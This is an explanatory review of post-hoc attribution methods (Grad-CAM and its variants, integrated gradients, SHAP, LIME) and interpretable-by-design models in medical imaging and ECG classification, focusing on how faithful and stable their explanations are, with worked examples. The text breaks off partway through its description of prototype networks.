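# Faithfulness and stability of post-hoc explanations compared with interpretable-by-design models

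## What faithfulness and stability mean for an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. In medicine the model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from the weights. Some researchers therefore run a separate procedure on the trained model, without changing it, to produce a post-hoc explanation. Others build an interpretable-by-design model, which computes its prediction through parts that its designers intend people to read, such as a layer of named clinical signs. An explanation that comes from the model's own computation in this way is called a built-in explanation. An explanation of either kind is faithful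 if it describes what the model did, and stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

One classifier might take a chest X-ray and return "pneumonia, 0.9", with a red patch over the lower right lung. Another might take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and return "ischaemia", meaning poor blood supply to the heart muscle, with certain time steps highlighted in each beat. Both displays are attributions, which are sets of scores for how much each pixel or time step counted towards the prediction. An attribution drawn as colours over an image is called a heat map.

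A doctor can conclude less from these outputs than their form suggests. The score of 0.9 may not mean that nine in ten such patients have pneumonia, because a model's scores can differ greatly from real frequencies when it is used at another hospital. If the map is faithful, the doctor can conclude that the score depended heavily on the part of the image under the red patch. The doctor cannot conclude that the patient has pneumonia there, or that the network responded to the cloudy tissue rather than to a tube lying across it. The same limits apply to the highlighted time steps in the ECG. If the attribution is unfaithful, the doctor cannot conclude anything about the model from it.

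### How a convolutional network reaches a score

Most of the image models in this literature are convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at every position. The sums form a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to the earlier feature maps, and the grids shrink along the way. The chest X-ray networks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reduce an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a stack of feature maps with only 7 × 7 cells each.

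A final step turns the stack into a score. Write A(k,i,j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, w(k) for the learned weight of that map, and b for a constant. A common design averages each map over its 49 cells, adds up the weighted averages and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + Σₖ w(k) · (1/49) Σᵢⱼ A(k,i,j)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output of 0.9 corresponds to a z of about 2.2. For an ECG, the filters slide along the time axis, and each feature map is a row of values instead of a grid.

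Anyone who has the weights can trace every one of these steps, but the model's size makes them hard to follow. The network in the pneumonia study had 6,963,081 parameters, and the value in a single cell of the last layer depends on a wide patch of pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of this, and it is faithful if what remains is true of the whole model.

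### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who held that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "causal validity", whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability", whether the explanation makes clinical sense to a pathologist.

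In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays pooled from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labeled positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The hospital was therefore a confounder, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the data without being a sign of the disease. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures classification accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. These maps explain the hospital network, so they do not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. But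 the pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals to 0.815 at a third, as one would expect if it had relied partly on where an image came from.

Suppose a pneumonia network has learned nothing except the token, and two heat maps are made for one of its predictions. The first highlights the token, which a radiologist would call absurd even though it accurately shows what the network used. The second highlights a cloudy area in the lower lung, which looks plausible but played no part in the prediction. Such a misleading map can easily occur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that a heat map may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, without showing what evidence the model used. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) consider the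 plausible but unfaithful map more worrying, since nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

Two explanations of the same ECG model can differ widely. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks for four heart conditions and applied 13 attribution methods to each. Clinical guidelines place the signs of ischaemia in the ST segment, a low stretch of the trace between two tall waves. One method, which distributes the output score backwards through the layers to the inputs, assigned 4.6% of its relevance to this segment. A variant that uses only the sign of the signal, not its height, assigned 63.8% to it for the same network. Random scores would have assigned 38.1%.

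The numbers measure agreement with the guidelines, which is plausibility, as Gumpfer and colleagues state. They do not show that the variant is the faithful one, because the network might have relied on the tall waves. A better reason to suspect the methods that multiply by the input is that they gave much the same pattern for all four networks, following the height of the signal, even though the four conditions show up in different parts of the beat.

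According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness through proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly, and these proxies rest on different assumptions. The most common proxy is to remove the highlighted part of the input and see whether the score drops. But suppose a network returns "pneumonia" if it detects either a cloudy lung or a portable-scanner label, and an image contains both. Each is sufficient for the output, so removing only one changes nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered.

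Faithfulness also doesn't indicate that a model is good. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that steer a model's explanations and found that neither better plausibility nor greater robustness to misleading shortcuts reliably brought higher faithfulness, also called fidelity. One method could make models more robust while making their explanations less faithful.

### Kinds of stability

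A claim about an explanation's stability is meaningful only if it specifies what changes. The term covers at least five different comparisons, and a poor result means something different in each.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly (noise, a small rotation) | Model and method | The method overreacts, or the model reached the same output by another route |
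| The random draws inside the method | Model, input and method | Sampling error |
| The training run (starting weights, order of the data) | Data, architecture and method | The new model computes something different, or the method is erratic |
| The architecture | Data and method | As for retraining, with a real difference between the models more likely |
| The explanation method | Model and input | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |

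Researchers usually test stability by making small changes to the input. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) call this property consistency in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration. They test it by varying the radiation dose and angle of simulated mammograms, because a patient who moves a little should not get a different explanation.

Repeated runs give the clearest test of stability, because the computation being explained is identical each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that estimate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features using a rule from game theory. These methods fill in "absent" features from a random sample of other cases. For one loan applicant whom a model had rejected with high confidence, the top three factors in the first run were credit amount,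 existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model had not changed, so the difference came entirely from the sampling. Methods without random draws, such as Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the last feature maps, pass this test automatically, so passing it is not evidence of their quality.

Retraining a model can change how it works inside without changing its accuracy, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. One pneumonia network might come to depend on the metal token and another on lung tissue, with the same AUC on images from the same hospitals. Faithful explanations of the two must differ. Instability after retraining may therefore reflect a real change in the model, and this applies to built-in explanations as much as to post-hoc ones. It still makes the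 explanation a poor guide to the disease, since the data support several accounts. Averaging over many models does not remove the problem, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that a combined explanation can hide substantial disagreement between the individual models. Changing the architecture raises the same issue, usually in a stronger form.

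Explanation methods can easily disagree about the same image. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* compares 15 relevance maps of a single pneumonia X-ray. Some concentrate on the cloudy area in the lower lung, while others give substantial weight to normal anatomy and background. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods define importance differently. Aktas and colleagues advise against choosing the map that fits clinical intuition, which would confirm the doctor's own view instead of testing the model. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are faithful, since several methods may share the same bias, as the ECG methods that followed signal height did.

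Stability cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. A program that paints the same red oval over the lungs of every patient is perfectly stable under input noise, repeated runs, retraining and a change of architecture, yet it never uses the model. In a milder case, Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random sample of other cases with a fixed summary of them made explanations vary less from run to run, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data. Some authors nevertheless treat stability as a sign of faithfulness. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), a study of ECG models, describes more stable explanations as more reliable because they reflect genuine model behaviour and not noise. Instability can still count against an explanation when the model's computation has stayed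 the same.

### How common each approach is

In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies of radiological cancer imaging published from 2017 to 2024. They found that 305 (82.2%) used post-hoc methods, 21 (5.7%) used intrinsically interpretable models and 45 (12.1%) combined the two. The interpretable models were not all deep learning, because the review's definition includes linear models and shallow decision trees. Seven of the 371 studies used newer designs built on concepts, prototypes (learned example parts) or causal structure.

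Few of these studies tested whether their explanations were faithful. Only 193 validated them in any way, most often by asking experts or users (104 studies), and 10 used quantitative metrics. The evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, is typical. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from correctly classified images, and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. Maps that had nothing to do with the network would have scored just as high if they covered the right part of the chest.

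Not everyone thinks that medical AI needs explanations. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that listed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability as recommended. They also cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) for the view that current methods often give false hope when the decision concerns an individual patient. Their own position is that explanations are not always necessary but help to build trust, which would make it important that the explanations are true.

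### What each kind of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof can show that no method with certain properties will succeed for every model in a given class, and no later experiment can overturn it. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and it does not establish how often the failure occurs in networks that hospitals would use.

Checks on trained models take less effort and work on real systems. Researchers can cover the highlighted region and see how the model's score changes, or replace the learned weights with random ones and see whether the heat map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. A change doesn't prove that the map is faithful, since a map may respond to the weights and still misrepresent them. Covering a region can also mislead, because a blank square in a tissue image is unlike anything in the network's training data, and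 the score may drop for that reason alone.

Experiments with a known answer come closest to testing faithfulness. The researcher arranges the data so that the model must depend on a chosen feature, then checks whether the explanation identifies that feature. Zech and colleagues carried out the first step, drawing 10,000 patients from each of two hospital systems and setting the pneumonia rates at 9.9% in one and 0.1% in the other. With Mount Sinai as the high-rate site, the network reached an AUC of 0.899 on images from the same two systems and 0.641 at a third. With equal rates, the figures were 0.739 and 0.732. The first network's much larger drop at the third system shows that it had learned to use the hospital as a cue, and a faithful explanation should reveal this. Such experiments don't establish whether a method that finds a planted cue also finds subtler ones that nobody planted.

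Researchers can compare the two approaches directly by training a post-hoc-explained model and an interpretable-by-design model on data from the same patients. This can show how much accuracy, if any, the interpretable-by-design model loses. Comparing the faithfulness of their explanations is harder, because the same measure does not suit both a map of pixels and a list of named signs.

Studies of clinicians show whether people diagnose better or faster with an explanation than without one, and Lago and colleagues argue that no other kind of study can. To save doctors' time, they propose that an explanation should pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before doctors evaluate it. Applied strictly, this order would reject the red patch over the metal token as implausible before anyone tested whether it was faithful to the network.

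## How Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Shapley values are computed

A trained network gives one score for each image, but that score can be divided among the pixels in many ways. An attribution method has to make choices that the network does not determine, such as what to put in place of a missing region. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report them with every heat map.

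### The plain gradient

The simplest attribution is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel becomes very slightly brighter. Write x(i) for the value of pixel i, and z, as before, for the network's total score. The gradient for the pixel is

g(i) = ∂z / ∂x(i)

Software computes this for all pixels in one backward pass through the layers, using backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights.

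A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In a linear model, z = b + Σᵢ β(i) · x(i), the gradient for feature i is always the coefficient β(i). The feature's contribution is β(i) · x(i), which is zero when the feature's value is zero. Researchers therefore often multiply the gradient by the input, but even the product can miss a feature that determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

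f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's only feature is x, the amount of cloudy tissue in an X-ray. The model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an explanation based on the gradient gives x no credit for the output.

Maps of pixel gradients in deep networks also tend to look like white noise, according to Draelos and Carin (2020) in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) add in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for two different classes, such as the cat and the dog in one photograph, can be nearly identical.

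### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided both problems by working with the last feature maps instead of the pixels. These maps respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and still keep their rough positions. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) has four steps:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
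2. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map: α(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂A(k,i,j).
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ α(k) · A(k,i,j)).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolating between the cells.

Take two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [8, 4]], with weights 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

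0.5 · [[4, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 · [[0, 0], [8, 4]] = [[2, 0], [−2, −1]]

and the cut at zero leaves [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The bottom row held evidence against the class, and it has vanished. If the network averages its feature maps before scoring, as in the design described earlier, the four cells before the cut add up to the image's whole contribution to z, which is −1. On balance the image counts against the diagnosis, yet the heat map shows a single bright spot.

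Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted only the features that raise the score for the chosen class. They reasoned that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that the maps located objects less well when those areas were kept. Removing them makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a doctor may well want to see the evidence against a disease.

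The display loses more information. Programs usually rescale the map so that its highest value is 1, which makes the brightest spot equally red whether its original value was 2 or 0.02. Readers therefore cannot use colour to compare the strength of the evidence in two patients. With 7 × 7 cells, as in the pneumonia network, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth outline of the red patch comes from interpolation and does not show where the network located the edge of a lesion.

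Studies that report using Grad-CAM may have computed different things. The original method takes the gradient of the score before the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found programs that take it after the softmax. A region can then be highlighted for "pneumonia" because it lowers the score for "normal", even if it doesn't affect the score for "pneumonia". Lerma and Lucas also found programs labelled Grad-CAM that drop negative gradients in step 2. For three-dimensional scans, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends the average in step 2 over depth as well as height and width.

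### HiResCAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++

The averaging in step 2 is harmless if every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, as in networks that average each map before scoring. In other networks, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. For example, the feature map [[4, 0], [0, 4]] might have a gradient of 0.6 in the top left cell, −0.2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives both active cells a value of 0.4, although the bottom right cell lowers the score. *MetaCAM* (2023) describes how averaging can hide a negative gradient behind a positive mean and highlight the wrong area.

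Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ [∂z/∂A(k,i,j)] · A(k,i,j)

In the example this gives 2.4 and −0.8. If the last feature maps feed directly into a single layer with a separate weight for every cell, these products are the terms the network sums to get its score. This is not guaranteed for HiResCAM when the network ends in several such layers. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical pictures in networks that average their maps before a single scoring layer.

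Draelos and Carin applied both methods to one chest CT model. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The HiResCAM maps are more plausible because they match the anatomy, but the argument that they are faithful is algebraic and depends on how the network's last layers are built. A more plausible map can be less faithful. When crowd workers compared maps for 250 pairs of ordinary photographs and labels, they judged the Grad-CAM maps to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most types of object, even though Grad-CAM's averaging had made them less accurate about the network.

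LayerCAM also uses each cell's own gradient, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. Suppose one feature map contributes 3 to a cell and another contributes −5. HiResCAM adds them to get −2, which would be hidden if negative totals were set to zero, while LayerCAM drops the −5 and gives 3. LayerCAM can therefore highlight a place where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*LayerCAM*) designed it to locate objects precisely, so they combine maps from several layers, because the larger grids of earlier layers show finer detail.

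Grad-CAM++ addresses a different weakness. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, consider three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost disappears from the picture. Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

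w(k) = Σᵢⱼ c(k,i,j) · max(0, ∂Y/∂A(k,i,j))

Here Y is the exponential of the class score, and the coefficients c are meant to give small patterns enough weight. Lerma and Lucas computed these coefficients for 10,000 photographs in a widely used network and found that nearly all were close to 1/2. Rescaling the map removes a constant factor, so the method reduces to Grad-CAM with positive gradients only. A pattern that fills few cells then still gets a small weight, which is the problem Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to solve. A few coefficients were far from 1/2, one of them around −1.4 million, because the formula divides by a number that can be close to zero.

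### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat curves by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference image that stands for "feature absent", and runs in a straight line to the actual image x. With F for the model's output and t for the fraction of the path covered, the attribution of pixel i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x(i) dt

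In the cloudy tissue example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Completeness doesn't determine how this total is divided among the pixels. The original paper argued that integrated gradients were the only path method to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to that paper's uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of conditions under which the method is unique within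 a class.

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more points if they do not. With a black baseline, the images along the path are dimmed copies of the original. The training data for a network trained on normally exposed X-rays contains few such images, so its gradients on them may be a poor guide to how it handles real X-rays.

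The main choice in integrated gradients is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that the network scores close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score being explained. They also recommend that it contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" fell to zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. For images, they use a black image and mention random noise as an alternative.

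The factor x(i) − x′(i) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so that pixel gets no credit. This makes a black baseline a problem in X-rays, where black carries a signal because it represents air. In a collapsed lung, air that has leaked into the chest shows up as a dark area. A network might detect the condition from that area, but a black baseline would give its darkest pixels almost no credit. A white baseline would give no credit to a bright metal token in the corner. Using an average image doesn't solve the problem, because regions that resemble the average then get too little importance, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

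The baseline also affects the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on what seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the edge and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. But if the lesions were dark, as small haemorrhages are, the negative values could instead result from the choice of baseline. Even a dark lesion is brighter than pure black, so a network that treats darkness as a sign of disease would give its interior a negative attribution.

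Averaging integrated gradients over many baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) do this in *Beyond Accuracy* for malaria in blood cell images, drawing the baselines from a set of background images. The result approximates Shapley values.

### Shapley values and SHAP

To explain the rule behind Shapley values, Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the amount by which the profit rises when that employee joins, averaged over all the groups that might already be there. In an attribution, the features take the place of the employees. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and n for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

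φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features join in random order.

Suppose an X-ray has two regions, A and B. The network's output is 0.1 with neither region, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

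| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, so Shapley values also satisfy completeness. A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. The Shapley values do not show this interaction, because a network in which A always adds 0.5 and B always adds 0.3 would have the same values.

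Averaging over orders helps when two features can replace each other. In the earlier example of a network that returns "pneumonia" for either a cloudy lung or a portable-scanner label, removing only one did not change the output. Suppose the output is 0.9 with either or both features and 0.1 with neither. The feature added first raises the output by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.4.

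Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it remains the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

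Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. An image divided into two regions needs four evaluations of the model, while one divided into 49 regions would need about 563 trillion. Treating each pixel as a feature is therefore infeasible.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of methods for estimating the values. One of them draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. For 49 regions, one order takes 50 evaluations, so 1,000 orders take about 50,000. Another, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of feature sets and fits a linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. A set of s features out of n has the weight

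(n − 1) / [ C(n,s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n,s) is the number of different sets of that size. With ten features, a set containing just one counts 70 times as much as a set containing five, since it shows more directly what a single feature does. If the fit included every set, the coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. With a sample they are estimates, which can differ from run to run.

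LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also switches off random groups of image regions, records the outputs and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the attribution. It gives more weight to altered images closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee show that this rule of thumb does not in general produce Shapley values.

### What counts as absent

A network with a fixed input size cannot leave a region out, so the region has to be replaced with something. In an image, the replacement might be black, a blurred copy of the region, its average colour or the same region from another patient's image. This choice affects the Shapley values. Suppose that the outputs in the example of A and B came from blacking out the missing regions. Blurring them instead might leave enough cloudiness for the network to return 0.4 with neither region sharp, 0.7 with only A sharp, 0.5 with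 only B sharp and, as before, 0.9 with both. A would then have a Shapley value of 0.35 instead of 0.5, and B would have 0.15 instead of 0.3. The network and the X-ray are the same, but the values now measure what each region's fine detail adds to the output, rather than what the whole region adds compared with black.

For tables of patient data, a fixed replacement value can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with sex as one of its inputs and zero as the baseline. A man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in the equivalent model that codes male as 1. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that a fixed value can also create combinations of features that no real case would have.

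The usual alternative is to draw the missing values from real data many times and average the model's outputs. A conditional draw takes them only from cases that resemble the patient in the features still present, while a marginal draw takes them from any case. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional draws but used marginal draws in practice, assuming that the features are independent. Later programs have used both, so the name "SHAP" alone does not identify which kind of draw a study used.

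Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show how much this matters with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In a medical version of it, a model uses only whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside and ignores whether the patient was in intensive care. Half of the patients in the data have both features, and the other half have neither. The model returns 1 for a bedside X-ray and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For a patient with both features, the explanation has to account for the difference of 0.5 between the model's output and this average.

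With conditional draws, learning that the patient was in intensive care raises the expected output to 1, because intensive care implies a bedside X-ray. Each feature gets 0.25, including intensive care, which the model ignores. With marginal draws, learning about intensive care does not change the expected output, so the bedside X-ray gets 0.5 and intensive care gets 0. Chen and colleagues cite a real model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

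Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal draws are correct because an attribution should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional draws too, because they show what information the model could be exploiting through correlated features. Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument if the aim is faithfulness. However, marginal draws can combine one patient's weight with another's body mass index, or one patient's lung with another's ribs, and the attribution then depends on how the model responds to patients who could not exist.

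### Time series

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds. At 500 measurements per second, each lead (one of twelve views of the heart's activity) has 5,000 time steps. Single steps make poor features because the signs that doctors look for, such as a lowered ST segment in ischaemia, span many steps. Deleting one value hardly changes the output, since the value can still be inferred from its neighbours 0.002 seconds away. Replacing it with a very different value creates a spike to which the network may respond. Computing exact Shapley values for one lead, with each step as a feature, would also take 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ evaluations.

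Researchers can instead group the steps into windows and treat each window as a single feature. Windows of 0.2 seconds would divide the recording into 50 parts of 100 steps each. A program then removes or restores whole windows, as it does with regions of an image. For integrated gradients, it can compute a value for each step and then add up the values in each window. Grad-CAM needs only a small change, averaging the gradients along the time axis, but its resolution is still limited. If the last feature maps have 50 positions, each covers 0.2 seconds, about twice as long as the tall spike of a normal heartbeat.

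Windows of equal length also fall on different parts of each beat, so one window may contain the end of one wave and the start of another. Cutting the trace at the landmarks of the heartbeat avoids this and makes it possible to remove the ST segment from every beat at once. If the segment were removed from only one beat, the same sign would remain in the others, and the test would wrongly suggest that the network does not use it.

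Zero is often a bad replacement for a missing window because it is a meaningful value. In an ECG, zero is roughly the resting level of the trace, and a normal ST segment lies close to it. Setting a lowered ST segment to zero therefore replaces a sign of disease with a sign of health. The resulting change in output may be informative, but it measures the effect of replacing an ischaemic segment with a normal one, not the effect of removing the segment's information. Setting a tall spike to zero deletes a heartbeat, and a missing heartbeat is itself a serious abnormality.

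A zero baseline also biases integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. Both methods assign zero attribution to a segment at zero, even if the network relied on that segment being normal, and they tend to favour tall waves. This fits what Gumpfer and colleagues saw in their ECG networks, where attributions from methods that multiply by the input followed the height of the signal. The same problem arises in other kinds of data because zero can be informative. A drug dose of zero records that the patient received none, and a standardised temperature of zero means an average temperature.

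The alternatives are to draw a straight line across the gap, insert the average shape of that segment, or copy the segment from other patients' recordings. A straight line keeps the trace continuous but erases the wave. An inserted segment looks more natural but can leave a sudden step where it meets the original trace, and convolutional filters respond readily to steps.

### What each method discards or assumes

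- The plain gradient covers only tiny changes to the input and misses a feature whose effect has levelled off.
- Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class, differences between the cells of a feature map and fine detail of position.
- Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM discard negative gradients before adding up the feature maps. HiResCAM keeps them, but is exact only for networks with a suitable final layer.
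- Integrated gradients assume a baseline and a straight path from it, and give no credit to an input value that equals the baseline.
- Shapley values assume a definition of "absent" and hide joint effects by dividing them among the features. SHAP usually adds sampling error.
- LIME assumes that a linear model describes the network well enough near the input.

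## How interpretable-by-design models work, and the case for them

Designers of interpretable models restrict how the model computes its score, which avoids some of the choices behind post-hoc attributions. If the inputs are a few clinical measurements, the restriction can cover the whole computation. Models of images and ECGs usually use an ordinary deep network for the early steps and restrict only the later ones, so their built-in explanations are exact for the later steps but don't cover the early ones.

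### Additive models

An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from age, temperature and blood oxygen, with b = −3. For a patient aged 70 with a temperature of 39 °C and an oxygen saturation of 90%, the curves might have heights of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1. Adding these to b gives 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. A doctor can read each height from a graph and work out exactly what the model would return at 37 °C, because the curves and b make up the whole model.

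Scoring systems are additive models that use step functions with whole-number values instead of curves. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes an algorithm-built system that estimates the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests gets 1 point for age, for a risk of 50.0%. The same person would get 0 points at 30, for a risk of 26.9%, and −1 at 45, for a risk of 11.9%.

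Explainable boosting machines are a more flexible kind of interpretable model. They learn a curve for each feature from the data and can add terms for pairs of features, which people can inspect as small grids. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists them among the accurate interpretable models for tabular data.

When Shapley values are computed with marginal draws for a purely additive model, each feature's value equals the height of its curve at the input minus the curve's average height over the data. The post-hoc explanation therefore matches the built-in one exactly, apart from the choice of zero point.

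Additive models work for tables because each column has a fixed meaning. In images, the same pixel position may show lung in one X-ray and a rib in the next, so interpretable image models need a network that first turns pixels into more meaningful features.

### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Radiologists do something similar when they compare a suspected tumour with typical examples. The original experiments used photographs of birds and cars, but ProtoPNet would process an X-ray in the same way.

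Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length that belongs to one class. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells, converts the distances to similarities and keeps only the highest:

s = max over cells of log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

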